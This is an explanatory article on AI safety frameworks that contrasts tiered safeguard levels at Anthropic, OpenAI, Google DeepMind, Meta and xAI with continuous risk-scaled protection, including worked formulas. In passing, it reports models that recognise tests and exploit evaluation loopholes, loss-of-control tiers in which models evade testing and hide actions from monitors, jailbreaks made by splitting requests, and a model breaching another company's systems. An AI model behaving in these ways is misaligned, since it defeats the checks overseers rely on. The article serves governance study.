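# Discrete Safeguard Tiers and Continuously Scaled Protections for AI Models

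## What is a safeguard tier, and what is the alternative?

A safeguard tier is a range of capability or risk within which an AI developer requires the same safeguards for every model. The developer defines a few tiers, and a model that moves into a higher one must have a stricter set of protections all at once. The main alternative is continuous scaling, in which required protection rises smoothly with estimated risk. Most large AI companies have chosen tiers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and numbered them so that ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2.

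Safeguards have drawbacks because filters use computing power, access limits shut out honest users along with dangerous ones, and tight security slows down the staff who work on a model. A developer therefore needs a rule for how much protection each model should get. Tiers and continuous scaling are two kinds of rule.

### Frontier models and why developers test them

These rules apply to frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows the UK government in defining these as general-purpose systems that can do many kinds of task and that match or surpass the abilities of the most advanced models at the time. GPT-4 was one of the paper's examples in 2024 but would not qualify now, because the most advanced models have improved since then.

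The danger comes from the same general ability that makes these models useful. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help a terrorist develop a toxin. Both abilities come from training rather than hand-written code, so a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do.

Developers test for only some possible harms. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its 2025 survey, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, describes growing agreement on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that automate AI research. Harm in these areas could be very large, could come quickly and might be impossible to reverse, which is a good reason to test before release rather than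 wait for accidents.

Any protection rule, whether tiered or continuous, has to rely on tests of a model's abilities that are far from exact. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can tell a test from real use and that exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. It is also difficult for developers to show that an ability is absent. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests had not ruled out that the models could give real help to a novice building a biological weapon.

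### Safeguards and the thresholds that trigger them

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Some safeguards change the model itself, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Others apply while the model is in use, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for malicious accounts, and limits on who gets access. Others protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters.

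None of these measures is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so developers layer several imperfect measures. "Required protection" therefore refers to a combination of different measures, and treating it as a single quantity that goes up or down is a useful simplification.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes an "if-then" procedure with two checks. The developer first writes down an ability of concern, such as giving novices meaningful help with a CBRN weapon. If tests show that a model has the ability, the developer adds the matching safeguards, such as tighter security and real-time monitoring. The developer then judges the residual risk, which is the expected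 harm that remains with the safeguards in place, and decides whether it is low enough to release the model or continue training. A model that crosses a capability threshold can therefore still be released to the public.

Such procedures began as voluntary policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that increasingly make the practice mandatory.

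Two other kinds of threshold appear in the same debates. A training-compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes such thresholds as proxies. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

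Computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to harm, since a small, efficiently trained model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it well for AI, which lacks aviation's long record of failures. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computation is, and easier to estimate than risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this as the reason capability thresholds have become the most common kind. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk past that limit, and then use capability thresholds to make most day-to-day decisions.

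The middle step, from a risk limit to a capability threshold, is the weak one because the developer has to estimate who would misuse an ability, how often they would succeed, and how much damage would follow. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, reports that several participants worried about this step. Two companies that accept the same risk could easily end up with different capability thresholds.

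### The staircase and the curve

Discrete safeguard tiers and continuously scaled protections both set the required protection, f(r), as a function of r, the estimated risk that a model would pose without added safeguards.

With tiers, the developer picks thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … and protection levels p₀ < p₁ < p₂ < …. A model below t₁ gets p₀, a model from t₁ up to t₂ gets p₁, and so on, so f is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. With continuous scaling, f rises smoothly, so any increase in r raises f(r), and a small enough increase raises it only slightly.

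To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose risk is scored from 0 to 100, the thresholds are 40 and 70, and the three tiers require 10, 40 and 80 units of protection. Under the continuous rule, the units of protection equal the risk score.

| Model | Estimated risk | Protection under tiers | Protection under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 10 | 39 |
| B | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| C | 69 | 40 | 69 |

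A and B pose nearly the same risk, yet the staircase gives B four times the protection of A (a cliff effect). It also gives B and C the same protection, although their risks are far apart. The curve gives A and B nearly the same protection and separates B from C. However, it requires much more precise measurement, because a developer who uses it has to know whether C is at 69 or 60, which makes no difference under the staircase.

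Older industries have used rules that combine discrete tiers with continuous scaling. In the UK nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, many industries require the operator to bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This duty sets no fixed package of measures, but it isn't purely continuous scaling either, because the protection required depends on its cost as well as on the size of the risk. Critics have called the duty vague.

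### Three places where a scheme can be stepped or smooth

The word "continuous" causes trouble because a protection scheme has three parts, and each can be stepped or smooth regardless of the other two.

| Part of the scheme | Stepped version | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of capability | Experts grade a model low, medium or high | A success rate on a long list of tasks |
| Rule that triggers action | Nothing changes until the success rate reaches 50% | Each further point of success raises the requirement a little |
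| Safeguard | The developer publishes the weights or keeps them private | Staff review a larger or smaller share of conversations |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) mixed smooth and stepped elements. It listed tasks that would show early signs of an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and a model with a 50% overall success rate on them would need ASL-3 safeguards. The measurement is nearly smooth, because a success rate can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. The rule is stepped, so models at 20% and 45% were treated the same on this test. The safeguards were also of both kinds. One was a maximum response time for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), which Anthropic could in principle set at any number of hours. Another was intensive testing by expert attackers, which each form of access to the model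 had to pass before release.

This scheme combines a continuous measurement with a stepped rule, as does the proposal by Anterola and colleagues. They express the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks as expected harm per year, which can take any value and changes with how a company releases the model. But they use this figure to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and they state that it does not settle release decisions.

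The three parts work in sequence. A test assigns the model a number, the rule sets a requirement based on that number, and the available safeguards determine how that requirement is met. A model x therefore receives protection g(f(m(x))), where m is the test, f the rule and g the available safeguards. If any of these functions can take only a few values, so can the protection, so protection can scale continuously only if all three are smooth.

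Strictly speaking, continuous scaling is a property of the rule f alone, so a developer could adopt a smooth rule and still have tiers in practice. Suppose that its only safeguard is the choice between publishing the weights, offering the model to everyone over the internet, and offering it only to vetted customers. Each model will land in one of those three arrangements, however finely the rule distinguishes between models. An argument about whether protection should be continuous can therefore be about better tests, a different rule, or more adjustable safeguards, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

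### The laboratory model

AI Safety Levels take their name and their general form from biosafety levels (BSLs), which American laboratories use for work with dangerous organisms. The levels come from a manual that US health agencies first issued in 1984. The manual is still advisory, and CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* names risk assessment as its core principle. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness office, describes four:

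- BSL-1 is for agents that do not regularly make healthy adults ill. Staff can work at an open bench, and the room needs a sink for washing hands.
- BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk. Doors close by themselves, and staff use a safety cabinet for any procedure that could cause infection through splashes or droplets.
- BSL-3 is for agents that may travel through the air and kill. All experiments take place in cabinets, and air flows from clean areas towards contaminated ones.
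- BSL-4 is for life-threatening airborne agents with no vaccine or treatment. The laboratory occupies an isolated zone or its own building, and staff shower before they leave.

Each biosafety level adds to the controls of the level below, as each ASL does. The level is set for a particular piece of work and depends on more than the germ involved. According to ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, the lead scientist and the institution's biosafety staff and committee choose it together after considering how the germ causes disease, how large a dose can infect someone, what the experiment involves, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.

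International guidance has since moved some way from fixed levels. The World Health Organization's manual had long served as a de facto global standard, and WHO (2021) announced a fourth edition that no longer equates a pathogen's risk group with a biosafety level. Each facility instead chooses the combination of controls that suits the task. The agency gave the example of COVID-19, for which people ran rapid tests outside any laboratory, while growing the live virus required much heavier precautions. This counts in favour of graded protection, but the approach depends on competent local staff and good evidence about each procedure, and AI developers have much less of that evidence.

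Anthropic described its levels as only "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. "ASL-3" refers primarily to a set of safeguards, just as "BSL-3" refers to a standard of containment. People also use "an ASL-3 model" to mean a model whose abilities call for those safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps the first sense, defining its ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures.

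Laboratories mostly classify agents that already exist, while the higher AI Safety Levels are for systems that nobody has built, an important difference that Anthropic pointed out from the start. Laboratories do meet unfamiliar organisms, but the top biosafety level was written around specific pathogens that scientists can study. A company defining the higher AI Safety Levels has to describe the danger and list the safeguards before it has an example of either. Anthropic compared this to "building the airplane while flying it" and chose to define the levels one at a time. Its 2023 table had full entries for ASL-1, ASL-2 and ASL-3. The ASL-4 row contained a promise to define the dangerous capabilities and their tests before training any ASL-3 model, and the ASL-5 row contained an ellipsis.

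## Which tier systems do AI companies use today?

Anthropic never listed safeguards for ASL-5, leaving only an ellipsis beside it. In 2026 it stopped listing safeguards for any future level, and it now uses the term "ASL" only for protections already in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for each kind of danger, so a model can reach a higher level for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. All three companies still have tiers, in that the response they call for changes only when a model crosses a threshold. They differ in how many thresholds they set and how much they decide in advance about what happens at each one.

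### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. In the first version, an AI Safety Level referred to both a class of models and the safeguards those models needed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

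These levels came with precise testing rules. Anthropic had to run its full set of tests every three months, or sooner if effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency gains) had grown fourfold. The tests also had to include a sixfold buffer, so that Anthropic would have warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, loosened much of this. "ASL" now referred only to groups of safeguards. Anthropic introduced the term "Capability Thresholds" for the abilities that trigger safeguards and "Required Safeguards" for the protections that must follow. The company wanted to target safeguards at specific abilities instead of assigning a whole model to one class. Reaching a threshold could now require stricter security, stricter deployment rules, or both.

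Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 safeguards when a model reached a 50% success rate on the self-copying test. Reaching that level now led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level needed ASL-3.

Anthropic also made its testing rules less exact. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was too weak to set a figure with confidence, and it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter cycle had pushed staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

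Anthropic published a review of its first year alongside these changes. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a set of placeholder tasks without updating the policy, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. The company judged that these lapses created no more than minimal risk, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. A less charitable reading is that it relaxed several of the rules it had just broken. Both readings can be true, because a rule that requires more precision than the tests can provide is easy to break and does little for safety.

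In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic withdrew a promise central to the original ladder, which was to define the tests for each new level by the time it had a model at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two.

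The reasoning behind the change is sound. Giving a whole model a single level makes sense only if dangerous abilities arrive together. If a model can help with a novel weapon but can't automate research, it's unclear what calling it an "ASL-4 model" would mean. Version 2.2, which followed two months later, only narrowed the set of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

### Thresholds without a list of controls

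In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its AI research thresholds, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already decided not to rely on that judgement alone, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later. Its central table has three columns, which list capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The rewrite thereby ended the old unconditional promise to pause.

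Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

- **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The weapons in question could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.
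- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the AI system, which has wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and deceit that serious sabotage is plausible.
- **Automated research and development.** AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

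The misalignment threshold depends on both what a system can do and how people use it. A company could stay below it by giving the same model less access, which is not possible with a threshold based on capability alone.

In the industry column, Anthropic asks a developer to make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control, and mentions safeguards only as things the argument will probably need. For novel weapons, for instance, it expects the argument to involve security of roughly SL4, the fourth of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined for protecting model weights. Anthropic explains in an appendix that it found listing controls for future capability levels "overly rigid", and now prefers to set out what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover.

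Anthropic's own column is more concrete. The company will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for non-novel weapons. For novel weapons, it will extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems check for threats, and internal testers who are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined. These plans look much like a list of controls for a future level, but Anthropic keeps the detailed goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise, and describes them as public targets rather than hard commitments.

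### One threshold in detail

The automated-research threshold has been the hardest to define, and Anthropic has reworded it twice since February. A developer meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Because yearly gains multiply, this requires more than twice the normal annual gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer would need an 81-fold gain in one year to meet the threshold.

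Three further conditions apply. The rate must be at least twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster acceleration if it continues. Version 3.1 clarified that doubling researchers' productivity does not count, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. Version 3.4 added that the company has not crossed the threshold if AI tools merely keep overall progress from slowing, however much slower it would have been without them.

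Even this definition left room for doubt. In August, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported that the evidence pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

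A model that crosses this threshold also counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report on such a model, at least one external reviewer must examine the unredacted text and publish an assessment. Zinner found no newer version of the policy on the company's website in mid-November, so Anthropic made the determination under these rules.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

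OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 with four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that the lower levels had little practical effect, since every decent model would reach at least Medium and everyone agreed that a Medium model could be released. But it considers their removal a loss, because the four levels had given people a rough scale, from no danger to extreme danger, for comparing models.

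OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the two remaining levels to three "Tracked Categories" of capability. OpenAI tracks a category only if it can trace a plausible path to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability.

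| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
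| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If OpenAI rates a model High, it must have strong safeguards before deploying the model and suitable security while developing it. Unlike BSL-3, which is one standard set of protections, the protections OpenAI requires for a High rating vary by category. For biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model acting on its own aims if staff will use it internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

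A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and all three Critical entries require it to halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI first applied the rating in September 2026, when, according to its *Path to Astra*, a model called Astra met the cybersecurity threshold.

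OpenAI's framework sets fixed thresholds but leaves much under these headings to judgement. It gives examples of suitable safeguards, but the requirement is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

OpenAI's current ratings by category show differences between models that a single overall level would hide. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched together on 17 November. Both are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but Astra is also High for self-improvement, while Sol is below that threshold.

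In the same table, Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for biological weapons. Both set a lower one for helping people who have basic training and a higher one for novel weapons. Their thresholds for automated research sound similar but are further apart. Anthropic's is a twofold acceleration, while OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold one. The two figures use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable, but a company could plausibly pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level.

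### OpenAI's second set of tiers

OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers harm on a much smaller scale, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

This framework has three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. Tier 1 covers everything below them, restoring a lower level that the Preparedness Framework had dropped. For loss of control, the tiers depend on how well a model can work independently and deceive. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations when someone prompts it to, a Tier 2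 model can reliably evade many forms of testing, and a Tier 3 model can hide its actions so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control scale exploratory. It has no graded scale yet for a fourth danger, harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

Under this document, OpenAI chooses safeguards to suit the model and the way it is released, then asks whether the residual risk is acceptable. No tier has its own list of safeguards. The tiers help staff estimate risk, and OpenAI bases the decision to deploy on that estimate. This is quite different from the original AI Safety Levels, in which the level itself determined the safeguards.

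### How far OpenAI's rewrite has got

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework. It did so after finding early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. OpenAI said that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

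OpenAI was vaguer in its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment, but gave no date. For any model at least as capable as one called Sol, it already required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

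These rules are also tiers, although they are not in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI set the thresholds by naming models instead of describing abilities. This is faster, because nobody has to agree on a definition or build a test. However, "Sol capability or higher" means little to outsiders who cannot compare the next model with Sol.

OpenAI has since made piecemeal progress, and as of mid-November it still used its 2025 levels while adding new requirements around them. On 28 September it issued early guidelines for training runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it treated full safety cases as an aspiration and was still "working on a framework to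 codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of 17 November, still assesses models against High and Critical.

If OpenAI builds its new framework around safety cases, it will move in the same direction as Anthropic, which already asks for arguments instead of lists. OpenAI has not said whether it will keep the High and Critical levels.

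### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The third version, published in September 2025, sets these levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

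Most of these dangers have only one critical level, but AI research has two, one for accelerating the work and one for automating it. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend how securely the model weights should be protected at each level, and it recommends stronger security for AI research than for weapons. For deployment, it relies instead on a safety case, an argument about the safeguards users encounter, which a company governance body reviews before general release. In April 2026 the company reportedly added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels.

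### Two contrasting designs

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework set three levels of risk. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model, would not release a high-risk one, and could release a moderate-risk one. The level depended on whether the model would help someone carry out a specific catastrophic scenario, taking safeguards into account, so better safeguards could lower a model's risk level enough for Meta to release it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, safeguards change only what the company may do with a model, not the model's capability rating.

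xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set numerical limits in its framework of August 2025. One was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons. Another was that it should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

These limits are easy to check, but they have two weaknesses as a guide to how much protection a model needs. Each limit is a single cutoff, so a model that answers 6% of restricted requests fails in the same way as one that answers 60%. The limits also measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, not how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. A very dangerous model and a fairly harmless one could both score 4% and pass, although the dangerous model's mistakes would do far more harm.

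### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Number of levels | What triggers a response | Form of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | Five planned, three with full entries | A model's capabilities, which place it in a class | Mostly a fixed list |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No ladder; four separate thresholds | Capability, or how people use the system | Company plans, plus an argument recommended for the industry |
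| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Two in each of three categories | Capability | An outcome at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three for each of three dangers | Capability, as a guide to residual risk | An outcome: acceptable residual risk |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | One or two critical levels for most dangers | Capability | A recommended security standard, plus an argument for deployment |
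| Meta (February 2025) | Three | Risk with safeguards included | A fixed decision: stop, withhold or release |
| xAI (August 2025) | One pass mark per test | Measured behaviour with safeguards on | An outcome: a score within the limit |

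## How would safeguards that scale continuously work?

With continuous scaling, a developer decides how much expected harm it will accept and then works out how strong the safeguards must be for each model. The calculation uses three quantities:

- **R** is the expected harm per year from the model if it had no safeguards.
- **e** is the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent.
- **T** is the tolerance, the most expected harm per year that the developer will accept.

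The harm that gets past the safeguards, R(1 − e), is the residual risk. The developer has to keep it at or below T:

R(1 − e) ≤ T, and therefore e ≥ 1 − T/R.

A model whose R is no higher than T needs no safeguards. For any other model, 1 − T/R is the weakest protection that will do. If T is 1, the requirement rises as follows:

| Harm without safeguards (R) | Share the safeguards must stop (e) | Share that may get through |
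|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 93.75% | 6.25% |

The share that may get through is a better guide to difficulty than e, which makes the later steps look easy because it rises by only 6.25 percentage points from 8 to 16. That share halves every time R doubles, so a model at 16 needs safeguards that let through half as much as those for a model at 8. If each halving takes about the same effort, the total effort rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of R. If the last leaks are the hardest to find, the total rises faster.

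Layers of safeguards help because each one can stop some of the harm that the others miss. If two layers each stop 75% of the harm and fail independently, together they let through 25% of 25%, or 6.25%, which is low enough for a model at 16. An attacker with one trick that defeats both layers will get through much more often.

Developers also differ in what they count as R. Traditional risk management starts from inherent risk, the level of risk before any safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations instead use marginal risk, the difference from a baseline, and that their baselines differ. Two companies could therefore apply the same formula to the same model and arrive at different safeguards.

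### Safeguards that adjust and safeguards that come in lumps

To raise e smoothly, a developer needs safeguards that it can strengthen a little at a time. A formula from Anterola and colleagues helps to sort them. It gives the harm that remains under a particular form of release, as a share of the harm under ordinary public access:

(access × capability × throughput × undetected share) + leakage

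Access is the share of would-be attackers who can use the model, capability is how much of its dangerous ability they can use, and throughput is how much they can do with it. The undetected share is how often they escape notice. Leakage covers ways around all these controls, such as stealing the weights.

A developer can lower each of the four multiplied factors by degrees. Rate limits reduce throughput, and the developer can set them at any number of requests per day. User vetting reduces access, and the developer can ask for more or less proof of who someone is, though in practice it may settle on a few levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for instance, has three levels of access for security professionals, and its filters block less of their work than they would for other users.

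Filters reduce the capability that attackers can reach, and their sensitivity is the clearest example of a safeguard setting that can be adjusted gradually. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity filters, meaning probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the filters would turn away more honest users. Anthropic can also make a filter less sensitive. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because, it says, waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model's release, and it later refined the filter.

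Monitoring can cover a larger or smaller share of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a lightweight filter reads every conversation and passes about 10% of the traffic to a more accurate filter that uses about three times as much computing power. Anthropic can raise or lower that share, which changes how much computing power the system uses.

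The same researchers also strengthened their safeguards by replacing separate filters on the user's messages and the model's answers with a single filter that read both together. This took about 50% more computing power. Attackers had found 13 serious holes in 695,000 attempts against the old design and found 2 in 226,000 against the new one, roughly half the rate. Two holes are too few for a precise comparison, and a count of holes isn't the same as e, since one hole might let through a great deal of harm or very little.

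The more hours a developer pays people to attack its own safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, the more holes they find for it to close. Attackers took an average of 27 hours to find each jailbreak that got past the old filters on all eight test questions. They found only one such jailbreak against the single filter, after 100 hours.

Leakage is harder to reduce gradually, because many of the safeguards against it can't be added in small steps. A network that holds model weights is either connected to the internet or not. Secure hardware protects the weights only once the developer has installed it everywhere the weights are used. A response team that can shut down an attack at any hour needs enough staff for every shift. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want continuous measures of safeguard strength where possible, but allow for this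 difficulty by accepting a short scale of security levels for protection against theft.

Safeguards that can only be added in large steps matter most for the most dangerous models. Leakage is added to the other terms in the formula, so better filters do not reduce it. If 2% of a model's potential harm would come through stolen weights, even perfect filters could not raise e above 98%. With a tolerance of 1, no model with an R above 50 would then be acceptable. The developer would have to buy the next large step in security, whatever it cost, before going any further.

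### Numerical risk targets

The most direct way to decide how strong the safeguards should be is to choose a number for T. The developer estimates the risk with the current safeguards, compares it with T, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and repeats. Koessler and colleagues note that many companies in other industries work this way. They also argue that a risk target, unlike a fixed list of controls, doesn't commit anyone to particular safeguards too early.

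Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might do this for an AI assistant that could help novices to cause large-scale harm. Their model treats safeguards as a cost in time. It has three steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered, and a red team tries to get the answers. The developer records how long each person takes to get past the safeguards.
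2. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long people keep trying, and their chance of success after any given time.
3. The developer adds the time spent on evading safeguards to the time each attempt takes, and recalculates the chance of success.

The expected harm per year is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how people's persistence varies. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates this once for a world with the protected assistant and once for a world without it, and the difference must stay below T.

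For example, suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant needs 30 days to get the answers for a plan, and the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would take another 60 days. The novice would then have the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards. Expected harm falls because many people will have given up by then. Stronger safeguards add more delay, so even small improvements lower the estimate of expected harm.

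Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep red-teaming after release and update the estimate as new jailbreaks appear. They simulated a sudden jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass T, so a developer that always fixed problems within one month would have acted in time. The method suits slow threats but fails if a few answers are enough to do serious damage within days. They call their calculation a toy model "with highly uncertain parameters", and some of its simplifying assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious versions of them.

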